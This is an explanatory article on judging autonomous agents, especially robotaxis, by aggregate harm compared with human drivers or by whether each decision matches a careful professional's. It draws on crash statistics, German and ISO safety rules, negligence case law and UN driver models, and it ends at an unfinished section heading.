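# Judging AI Agents by Total Harm or by Each Decision: Positive Risk Balance and Professional Conduct Standards

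## What are the two ways of saying how safe an AI agent must be?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. A self-driving taxi is one, and other agents work in medicine, law, offices and computer networks. All of them make errors, so whoever licenses or buys an agent has to decide how much error to accept. They can set that limit in two ways. An aggregate target caps the total or average harm that the agent causes over many cases. Its best-known form, which German automated-driving ethics calls a positive risk balance, requires the agent to cause less harm than humans do in the same work. A conduct standard requires each decision to be one that a careful and competent practitioner could have made in the same circumstances.

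An agent can meet the aggregate target and still fail the conduct standard. Suppose a city's robotaxis injure half as many people per kilometre as its human taxi drivers did, but one robotaxi repeats a real incident described in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). In that incident, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. The robotaxi's software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled over with the person trapped underneath. A careful driver who had just run someone over would find out where the person was before moving the car.

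The dragging happened, but the halved injury rate is assumed for the example. Even with this injury added to the year's count, the imagined service can still be far safer than the drivers it replaced, and an official who compares the two counts would keep it running. If a human had been driving, a court hearing the pedestrian's claim would look at the moment when the car set off again.

### Both tests in one line each

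A positive risk balance needs a measure of harm, a reference human and a stated mix of cases. Let w(x) be the share of cases of type x in the mix, A(x) the average harm when the agent handles such a case, and R(x) the average harm when the reference human does. The agent passes if

Σ w(x) · A(x) < Σ w(x) · R(x)

The mix of roads matters a good deal. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) gives the average distance between fatal crashes as 228 million kilometres in the United States and 661 million on the German Autobahn. An agent that drove only on the Autobahn and had one fatal crash every 400 million kilometres would look much safer than American drivers but would be more dangerous than human drivers on the Autobahn.

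Because the test compares totals, good results elsewhere can outweigh a bad result in one type of case. Suppose humans have ten fatal crashes over some long distance, 1% of it in fog, and their risk is the same in fog as in clear air. An agent that is ten times as dangerous as humans in fog and half as dangerous otherwise would have about six fatal crashes over the same distance, so it would pass comfortably.

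For the conduct standard, let a(x) be the action the agent takes in case x, and C(x) the set of actions that a careful and competent practitioner could have taken there, knowing what the agent could have known at the time. The agent passes if

a(x) ∈ C(x) for every case x

C(x) is a set because careful practitioners differ, and the agent need not find the best action in it. The formula includes neither harm nor frequency, so an action outside C(x) is a breach even when nobody gets hurt. One driving automation system on Koopman and Widen's list rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour because its makers had programmed it to. Under this test, each rolling stop is a breach, whether or not anyone was crossing. An action inside C(x) can pass even if it leads to a death. It is arguable whether the robotaxi's driving before it first hit the pedestrian was inside C(x), since Koopman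 and Widen think more defensive driving might have avoided the impact.

No human profession meets its standards in literally "every case", since even surgeons and drivers sometimes lapse. Anyone who applies the test to an agent that has made millions of decisions will probably have to review a sample and tolerate a small rate of breaches. Like the positive risk balance, that rate describes many cases together, but it counts breaches rather than injuries.

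### From a German ethics rule to an ISO specification

The phrase "positive risk balance" goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel that Germany's transport minister appointed. In Rule 2, the commission wrote that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under Rule 3, technically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out introducing the systems if the balance of risks is positive.

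So Rule 2 makes a lower total a necessary condition, but only after it places the protection of individuals above all utilitarian considerations and sets the complete prevention of harm as the objective. Other rules restrict how a lower total may come about. Vehicles must drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users (Rule 5). In an unavoidable accident, programmers may not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition, offset victims against one another, or let those who create traffic risks sacrifice people who have no part in creating them (Rule 9).

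The Ethics Commission forbids offsetting victims against one another but approves of software that minimises their number, because nobody knows who will be in the crash when programmers write the software. It considers a general instruction to minimise injuries defensible if the instruction lowers the risk to every road user equally, since it was then in the interest even of those it later harms. The commissioners compared this with vaccination, which protects everyone beforehand and injures a few people whom no one could have named. They offered the argument only for crash programming. Applied to licensing, it would be a stricter test than the formula above, since total harm can fall while the risk to one group, such as cyclists, rises.

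Two years later the car industry adopted the positive risk balance as its overall goal, in a paper that Wood and colleagues wrote for eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. They drew their method as a house, with the balance as the ridge of the roof and twelve principles of automated driving beneath it, including obeying traffic rules and behaving in ways other road users can predict. The Commission had written only of "human driving", but the companies chose the average human driver as their standard. That driver is fairly good. On the German figures they cite, people drive about 300,000 kilometres between crashes of any severity and some 700,000 in a lifetime, so each person has two or three crashes. In another change, the companies accepted that an automated system might do slightly worse than humans in rare scenarios, provided that the balance across all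 situations stayed positive.

That allowance follows directly from comparing totals, but it is harder to reconcile with a rule that puts individuals first. The companies' glossary defines the balance as a lower remaining risk and fewer crashes than the average driver, without giving individuals priority. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, observe that industry discussions usually focus on this criterion from a report that set several limits. They name Waymo and Cruise as robotaxi companies that made it their main public claim about safety.

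The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then included the idea in its technical report *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804, 2020). The report's introduction offers methods to achieve a positive risk balance and to avoid unreasonable risk, and one of its clauses has both aims in its title. The aims are different. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, and a system could reduce total harm while still posing such a risk in some contexts. Koopman and Widen complain that people often assume that meeting one aim also meets the other, and they cite incidents like the dragging as reasons for doubt.

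In April 2025 ISO replaced that report with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. Its introduction mentions fewer crashes related to human drivers as a major goal of deploying the technology and says success depends on "ensuring safety", but it no longer uses the phrase "positive risk balance". The contents now list "quantitative risk balance" as one of five "example solutions" under risk acceptance criteria. Since 1 December 2025, ISO has listed the specification as published and to be revised.

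A related standard, ISO 21448, treats the balance in a similar way. It covers hazards that come from incomplete specifications or technical limits rather than from a faulty component. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it lists a positive risk balance as one of several rationales for accepting a risk, each of which needs a benchmark for comparison. Another rationale is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which depends on what further measures are feasible. Engineers who follow these documents may therefore choose a rationale other than a positive risk balance, whereas the German rule made that balance a condition of licensing.

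### The law of negligence

The conduct standard comes from a much older source, the civil law of negligence, under which someone who carelessly injures another person must pay compensation. The injured person has to show that the other owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused the injury by doing so. The required standard is roughly what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, knowing what was known at the time. It is objective, so a clumsy or inexperienced person is held to the same standard as anyone else. A good record does not lower it either. If a surgeon leaves a clamp inside a patient after five thousand successful operations, the court judges the surgeon's conduct in the operation that went wrong.

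Courts compare people in skilled occupations with a competent member of their profession instead of a reasonable person. They developed this standard of care largely in cases about medical treatment, and the conduct standard for AI agents borrows only part of it. A negligence claim requires an injury, but a reviewer applying a conduct standard to an agent can record a breach after a near miss or a reckless action that happened to end well.

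The analogy is also imperfect because a court does not order a car to pay damages. The Ethics Commission expected responsibility to shift from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and public authorities, and it compared automated systems to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise such risks. That standard applies to the manufacturer's conduct. A careful company can still build a car that makes a careless decision, and under a conduct standard in the sense used here, that decision would be a breach even if no one owed compensation for it.

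Writing down C(x) beforehand is also difficult. The Ethics Commission noted in Rule 8 that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and that judges reach such verdicts afterwards, taking special circumstances into account. It doubted that anyone could turn these verdicts into general rules for a program. Its doubt concerned real dilemmas, in which saving one life means taking another. Most careless decisions involve no such dilemma, so we don't need to resolve one to know that a driver should look for pedestrians before pulling away.

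### Average or careful, total or single

People arguing about these tests often treat two separate choices as one. The first is whether the reference human is the average practitioner or a careful and competent one. The second is whether to judge the total harm or each decision. Either answer to the first can be combined with either answer to the second, which gives four possible requirements.

| What is judged | Reference: average driver | Reference: careful and competent driver |
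|---|---|---|
| **Total harm** | The agent causes less harm than average drivers would over the same trips. This is the industry's positive risk balance. | The agent causes no more harm than careful and competent drivers would over the same trips. |
| **Single decision** | Each decision is one that ordinary drivers commonly make. Rolling through an empty junction may pass. | Each decision is one that a careful and competent driver could have made. This is the conduct standard. |

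The lower left combination is weak. Koopman and Widen grant that human drivers can and do make every type of mistake on their list, so nearly all of those mistakes would pass a test based on what ordinary drivers sometimes do. The upper right combination is a serious option. It is stricter than the industry's standard and harder to apply, because ordinary crash statistics mix careful drivers with drunk, tired and distracted ones. Someone has to estimate how often the careful drivers alone would have crashed.

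Critics who find the average driver too low a bar are asking for a move from the left column to the right. That would not help the dragged pedestrian, because a fleet could cause less total harm than the most careful drivers alive and still occasionally drive off with a person under the car. Only the bottom row, which judges each decision, counts that decision against the fleet regardless of its total harm.

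The common promise that an agent will be "as safe as a careful and competent driver" could refer to total harm or to each decision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses similar words, including "level of safety", as does UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, with "overall level of risk". "Level" suggests a total, but "careful and competent" is how lawyers describe the way someone drives. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that the UN wording would allow a comparison by accident statistics, by statistics on rule violations or by changes in traffic flow. Accident statistics measure total harm. Counts of rule violations come closer to judging decisions, although breaking a traffic rule is not always the same as driving carelessly.

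Suppose that careful and competent drivers would injure four people over a certain number of trips, and that an agent injures three over the same trips, including a pedestrian it hits and then drags. The agent has kept a promise to injure no more people than those drivers would, but it has broken a promise to drive as carefully and competently as they do, because it pulled away after hitting the pedestrian.

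## How is a positive risk balance measured and proved?

To apply the formula for a positive risk balance, someone has to estimate the harm an agent causes and the harm humans would cause in the same cases. Engineers at BMW have worked out a detailed procedure for automated cars. They adapted it from a European method for weighing up new medicines, because drug companies also have to make their case before many people have used the product. Their measure of safety is the average distance between collisions:

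safety performance = kilometres driven ÷ number of collisions

The automated system has a positive risk balance if its figure is higher than the human one. BMW's engineers make this comparison throughout a project. They set a target from human crash data, divide it among the situations the car will encounter, test the system in simulation and on the road, and keep checking after customers have bought the car.

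### Choosing the harms and the reference human

Counting collisions is too crude, because a collision that scrapes a bumper counts as much as one that kills someone. A regulator could instead give each harm a weight and add them up, but whether the agent passes may then depend on the weights. Suppose a death counts for 100 points, a serious injury for 10 and a slight injury for 1. Over a given distance, humans cause one death, 10 serious injuries and 100 slight ones, which makes 300 points. Over the same distance, the agent causes two deaths, 5 serious injuries and 30 slight ones, which makes 280, so it passes despite causing twice as many deaths. If a death counts for 200 points instead, the agent fails by 480 to 400.

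BMW's engineers calculate a separate figure for human drivers at each level of severity and leave out the monetary cost of accidents. They class a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so a crash that kills a pedestrian and leaves the driver unhurt is a fatal crash. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also reports several outcomes separately. It puts deaths and serious injuries in one category because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if only serious injuries were counted.

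The human and robotaxi crash rates must also count the same thing. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should compare its rate with 3.3. If it used 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% more dangerous.

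In practice, the reference human is usually the average driver in the available statistics, which include drunk drivers. To exclude them, an analyst would have to subtract both their crashes and their miles, and reliable figures for their miles are hard to find. If drunk drivers drive 2% of the miles and have 20% of the crashes, everyone else's crash rate is 18% below the average. An agent that is 10% safer than the average driver would then be more dangerous than the average sober driver.

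Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, on the grounds that this measures the effect on existing road safety. When it tests collision avoidance, it also uses a stricter reference, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. It cannot calculate a crash rate for that driver because people move in and out of that state, and nobody knows how many miles they drive in it.

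### Matching the exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity over which an analyst counts harm, such as miles driven. When an analyst compares an automated car with human drivers, the human miles should resemble the car's miles in every way that affects risk. The obvious baseline is human driving within the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself.

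BMW's engineers think this is too narrow. Their example is a system that drives on German motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour. A human who crashes at 180 is outside the system's domain, but would not have been going that fast with the system driving. They therefore include such crashes in the human baseline, along with every other type of crash the system could affect, whoever was at fault. This seems fair as long as drivers who like to go 180 leave the system on, because if they switch it off to go faster, it gets credit for crashes it does not prevent.

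Human crash rates differ between cities as well as between types of road. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Risk also varies within a city, so Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the districts where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

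The human rate itself is uncertain when the harm is rare. On German motorways, the distance that passenger cars covered between fatal collisions ranged from 591 million to 782 million kilometres, depending on the year. A company that took its target from a bad year would have an easier task than a competitor that started in a good one. BMW's engineers propose averaging five years and then adding a margin:

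target = average human distance between collisions + 2 × its standard deviation

They recommend a further safety factor for doubts about sensors, simulations and the data, and note that drug regulators use a factor of ten when unsure of a safe dose.

### Estimating the agent's rate before launch

The German ethics rule requires a reduction in harm before licensing, when the new system has hardly any crash record, and building one could take a long time. BMW's engineers imagine a manufacturer that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each driving itself 5,000 kilometres a year on the motorway. After five years the fleet would have covered about 310 million kilometres, roughly half the average distance human drivers cover between fatal collisions. At the human crash rate, it would have had about 280 collisions, 33 of them with injuries.

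They therefore turn to simulation. For each type of situation, such as another car cutting in, the program draws starting speeds, gaps and traffic levels from distributions based on real driving. It runs these cases once with a model of a human driver and once with the automated system. Let f(s) be how often situation s arises and r(s) the chance that it ends in a crash, with A for the agent and H for the human. The predicted ratio of crashes is then

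Σ f_A(s) · r_A(s) ÷ Σ f_H(s) · r_H(s)

How often each risky situation arises has to be simulated separately, because an automated car changes the traffic around it. In BMW's trial run, the system kept larger gaps than human drivers do, so other cars cut in more often, but the chance of a crash after a cut-in fell by 57%. Crash risk stayed the same or rose slightly at the end of a traffic jam and when a pedestrian crossed the motorway. It also rose when the system gave up control, the driver did not respond and the car braked to a halt in its lane. After weighting the results by German accident statistics, the engineers predicted 31.8% fewer crashes overall.

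That was a demonstration with an invented system, and its result depends heavily on the human driver model and the list of situations. If the list omits a pedestrian trapped under the car, that danger adds nothing to the agent's total. The overall figure can also hide a transfer of risk to one group of road users. After launch, BMW's engineers would record near misses as well as crashes, since near misses are more common, but they acknowledge that nobody fully knows how well near misses predict crashes.

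### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose an agent has handled n cases without causing serious harm. If the chance of serious harm in each case is p, the probability of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the agent's rate of serious harm is about 3/n.

If human drivers cause one death per 74 million miles, an agent needs about 222 million miles without a death to show that it is safer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). It works for any agent whose harms can be counted. If people in an office job cause serious harm once in 10,000 decisions, an agent doing the same job needs about 30,000 decisions without serious harm to show that it is safer.

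A good agent can easily fail a test that allows no serious harm. An agent that causes serious harm once in 20,000 decisions, half as often as humans, has only a 22% chance of causing none in 30,000 decisions. A fair trial therefore has to be long enough to allow some harm. In 200,000 decisions, humans would cause serious harm about 20 times. If the pass mark is no more than 12 times, an agent no better than humans would pass about 4% of the time, and one with half the human rate would pass about 79% of the time. Statisticians commonly aim for at most 5% and at least 80%, so it takes about 200,000 decisions to show that a halved rate is really lower.

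| What the trial has to show | Human rate: one serious harm in 10,000 decisions | Human rate: one death in 74 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is safer, after no harmful events | 30,000 decisions | 222 million miles |
| The agent is safer, after one harmful event | 47,000 decisions | 351 million miles |
| A halved rate is really lower, with an 80% chance of success | About 200,000 decisions | About 1.5 billion miles |

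These figures assume that the human rate is known exactly, which is roughly true of road deaths but rarely of office work. If researchers have to estimate it from a human sample the same size as the agent's, they need about 370,000 decisions from each. The figures also assume that the cases are independent. A fleet of cars, or a thousand copies of an office agent, runs the same software and can repeat the same mistake, so a long clean record on easy cases is weak evidence of how it will handle difficult ones.

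Large improvements are much easier to prove. An agent that causes serious harm at a tenth of the human rate would have a 92% chance of making 47,000 decisions with no more than one such harm. This is why Waymo can already make a convincing statistical case for some outcomes.

### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways for both groups. The counts below are approximate, and some are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

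| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. There were only three of the most serious crashes, but the 95% interval around that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end would be a reduction of about 85%. The true count may be slightly higher, because Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time.

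For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, although it thinks people probably under-report those too, so those comparisons may slightly understate the reduction.

Waymo also seems likely to have a lower injury-crash rate than careful and competent drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver. To beat Waymo, these drivers would need a rate below 18% of the average, and even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit by someone else.

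There is much less evidence on deaths alone. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If human drivers cause one death per 74 million miles, Waymo would need more than five times its present mileage to prove that it had halved that rate. Its researchers have instead replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with Waymo's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulation includes only crashes that humans had, it leaves out fatal crashes that only a computer would cause.

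The company published these comparisons itself, but it took its crash data from federally required reports and released the data for others to check.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

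The researchers spent most of their effort making the two sets of crashes comparable. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police for only 22% of these crashes. They counted a crash with a deployed airbag, for instance, but not one where somebody complained of pain and then left.

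Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At the human rate, they would have had about 203. Sampling error in a count of 64 would put the true reduction between about 60% and 76%, and the researchers would have had to reject another 139 reportable crashes by mistake to erase the gap. The researchers' counting rule was also a little unfair to Waymo, because its total includes every crash that a reasonable person would have reported, while the human total includes only those that people did report, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

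The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses can differ on a single city because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts for where in the city it drives. Their results for injury crashes across all the cities studied are very close, and IIHS found an 81% reduction.

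The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo did not drive on freeways during the study, and that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. If the human totals include freeways, and freeways carry more than 22% of the miles, the overall human crash rate is lower than the rate on city streets, which would bias the comparison against Waymo.

The findings apply only to Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. IIHS (2026) asked the federal regulator in April to make every company report its monthly mileage by location. Without that data, outsiders cannot check a company's claim of a positive risk balance.

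### Safety equipment can hide a worse driver

Crash statistics reflect both the driver and the car. Robotaxis are fairly new and carry expensive sensors, while many of the cars people drive are old. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue comparisons like Waymo's mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

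In principle, a computer can drive worse than humans and still cause fewer injuries if its cars have better safety equipment. Suppose human drivers make 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance, and the equipment in their ordinary cars prevents 20 of the resulting injuries, leaving 80. A computer driver makes 120 mistakes over the same distance, but its better equipment prevents 72 injuries, leaving 48, which is 40% fewer than the humans' total. If the humans drove cars with the same equipment as the computer's, their mistakes would cause only 40 injuries, fewer than the computer's 48.

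The evidence suggests that equipment explains only part of the gap between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. By Waymo's figure, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and those are only about a quarter of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the whole human fleet and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These percentages imply that the newer human-driven cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than the whole fleet, a real benefit but far smaller than Waymo's. Newer cars may still lack some of a robotaxi's equipment, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the computer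 driver from that of the equipment.

Empty seats can also make a robotaxi look safer. A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt, but *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The matching 82% reductions in injuries and airbag deployments support that reply, although the airbag data do not settle whether better equipment explains some of the reduction.

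How much it matters to separate the car's effect on safety from the software's depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries can count the benefit of a better car, since its residents get that benefit too. A manufacturer that plans to install the same software in a cheaper car needs to know how well the software drives. As human drivers buy better-equipped cars, the human crash rate should fall, so a computer driver that passes today could fail later without getting worse.

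### What happens when the software changes?

Robotaxi companies keep updating their software, so a record of hundreds of millions of miles covers many versions of the driver. If each update counts as a new driver, the count of miles without a death restarts at zero with each one. Counting the earlier miles toward the new version assumes that it is at least as safe as the old ones, which still has to be proved.

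Waymo pools all its driverless miles. It argues that splitting them by software version would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far, but it is a poor way to detect a bad update. Suppose the latest version had driven 20 million of the 271 million miles and injured people at three times Waymo's usual rate. It would have had about 40 injury crashes instead of 13, but the pooled reduction in injury crashes would only have fallen from 82% to just under 80%.

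Data from that version alone would show the extra injuries, but probably not a similar rise in deaths and serious injuries. At Waymo's usual rate, 20 million miles would produce only about 0.2 such crashes, and at triple that rate about 0.7, so the most likely count is zero in both cases. The same problem arises when a supplier replaces an office agent's underlying model after 30,000 harmless decisions.

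Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by testing it against the company's own acceptance criteria, aiming to show that no unreasonable risk remains. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether the approval process works.

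## How is one decision judged against a careful professional's?

A reviewer can apply the conduct standard to a single decision, without waiting for millions of miles of data. The reviewer imagines a careful practitioner in the agent's place and works through five steps:

1. Fix the reference human's skill, attention and general knowledge.
2. Reconstruct what that person could have known at the time.
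3. List the actions that such a person could defend.
4. Check whether the agent's action is on the list.
5. If it is not, ask whether the difference caused the harm.

For the robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, the reference human is a sober, attentive driver of ordinary skill. That driver would know that the car had just hit someone who was now out of sight. The driver could defensibly stay put, get out to look or call for help, but not drive off, so the robotaxi's decision to pull over was a breach. That decision caused the injuries from the dragging but not those from the impact.

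Software makes the second step harder. The robotaxi's program had lost track of the pedestrian, so it had no record of anyone under the car. If the reviewer assumed the reference driver knew only what the program was tracking, an agent that lost track of people could run them over without breaching the standard. The reference driver should know whatever a careful person could have worked out from the car's sensors and the events of the last few seconds. This makes the test stricter for an agent with better sensors. If a roof scanner can detect a child over a parked car, a careful driver with that scanner would slow down for the child.

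Only a court deciding on compensation needs the fifth step.

### When professionals disagree

Judges have long applied the third step in cases about medical treatment. Doctors often disagree, and judges have no medical training, so the courts needed a rule about whose opinion counts.

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam, a psychiatric patient, fractured his hips when his doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs too dangerous. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

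Under *Bolam*, a wide range of actions is acceptable, including some that only a minority of professionals support. A group of professionals can therefore protect a bad habit by agreeing to defend it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, addressed this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had two attacks of breathing difficulty. The nurses called a doctor, but she did not come, and the boy then collapsed and suffered brain damage. The hospital admitted that a doctor should have come. Only putting a tube into his windpipe would have prevented the collapse, and the doctor said she would not have done that even if she had come.

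The case therefore depended on whether a careful doctor could have decided against the tube, and the experts disagreed. The Lords held that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, although they expected this to be rare. They accepted the opinion against the tube because the procedure has risks and the boy had seemed well between attacks. His family lost because the doctor's failure to come, though an admitted breach, had not caused the injury.

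American courts traditionally judged doctors by the custom of their profession, and following it was usually a complete defence. In most other trades, custom is only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. Some states have since moved away from custom for doctors too, towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do. An early and controversial exception to the custom rule was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's supreme court found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, but the test was cheap and harmless.

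These rules can lead to different verdicts on the same decision by an AI agent. If most taxi drivers in a city pass parked cars so closely that an opening door would hit the taxi, a robotaxi that does the same passes a test of custom. It passes *Bolam* if some responsible driving experts defend the habit. Under *Bolitho*, those experts would also have to explain why the time saved is worth the risk to people getting out of parked cars.

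*Bolitho* seems the best model of the three for AI agents. A few companies make most robotaxis, so a rule based on the industry's own custom or opinion would let them set their own standard. *Bolitho* also allows for disagreement among experts, which a majority vote would not.

### A careful driver in numbers

A court can hear experts at length about one decision, but an engineer has to test thousands of situations before a car goes on sale. One solution is to replace the careful driver with a formula. UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), does this for systems that take over driving in a motorway lane. In conditions where the regulation sets no specific test, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. An annex offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance.

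The simpler model covers three emergencies, including a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead. The simulated driver brakes but never steers to avoid a collision. It notices the cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach their full strength of 0.774 g, which slows the car by about 27 kilometres per hour every second.

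Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and the other car cuts in at a steady 70. The gap between them closes at 30 kilometres per hour, or 8.3 metres per second. The table shows how much of the gap the careful driver uses up before the two speeds match.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 seconds | 3.3 metres |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 seconds | 6.3 metres |
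| Brakes reaching full strength | 0.6 seconds | 4.5 metres |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 seconds | 2.4 metres |
| **Total** | **2.55 seconds** | **16.5 metres** |

If the gap was 20 metres when the driver noticed the drift, the careful driver avoids the crash with 3.5 metres to spare. If it was 12 metres, only 2.4 metres are left when braking begins. The careful driver then hits the other car about 0.3 seconds later, at a closing speed of 28 kilometres per hour, provided that car has moved far enough across to be in the way. By this model, only the 20-metre cut-in is preventable, so an automated car that crashed in the 12-metre case would have done no worse than a careful human.

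UNECE also sets a binding formula for cut-ins, based on how soon the cars would collide, measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. For a car of ordinary width moving sideways at one metre per second, the formula gives a limit of 15 or 16 metres in this example, close to the model's. Under the annex, automated systems are expected to avoid some crashes that a human could not.

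The regulation gives no sources for its precise numbers, though they look like measurements of careful drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both UN models with real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from an American project that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads. In each, another car cut in and the driver, with no recorded distraction, braked in time. The researchers then simulated the events, replacing the driver's braking with each model's response.

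The simpler model generally braked later than the real drivers, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. The other model, which brakes gently at first and harder as the danger grows, generally braked much earlier than the drivers. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the simpler model is not careful enough and that the other may be too careful, because it seems to react to small sideways movements.

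The three crashes are weaker evidence than they seem. Humans had avoided a crash in every event in the sample, so a model exactly as good as those humans might still crash in a few through unlucky timing. The late braking is stronger evidence because it was a general pattern, so an automated car could match the simpler model and still respond more slowly than ordinary attentive drivers.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

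Waymo's stricter reference is NIEON, a computer model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo's researchers based the model's response times on recordings of real people in crashes and near-crashes. Response time depends on how the danger develops, so a driver reacts quickly to a car that suddenly swerves but takes longer to recognise one that drifts slowly out of its lane.

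Waymo judges a crash by simulating what would have happened if this driver model had been in its car's position when the conflict began. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed. Olleja and colleagues tested only the UN models, so their results don't show how closely Waymo's model matches real drivers.

Both Waymo's model and the simpler UN model start the comparison when the emergency starts. The driver in the UN model doesn't respond to a neighbouring car until it has drifted 0.375 metres, even if its indicator is flashing and a lorry is blocking the lane ahead of it. Careful drivers often avoid emergencies by noticing such signs early, but neither model measures this.

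### The Santa Monica collision

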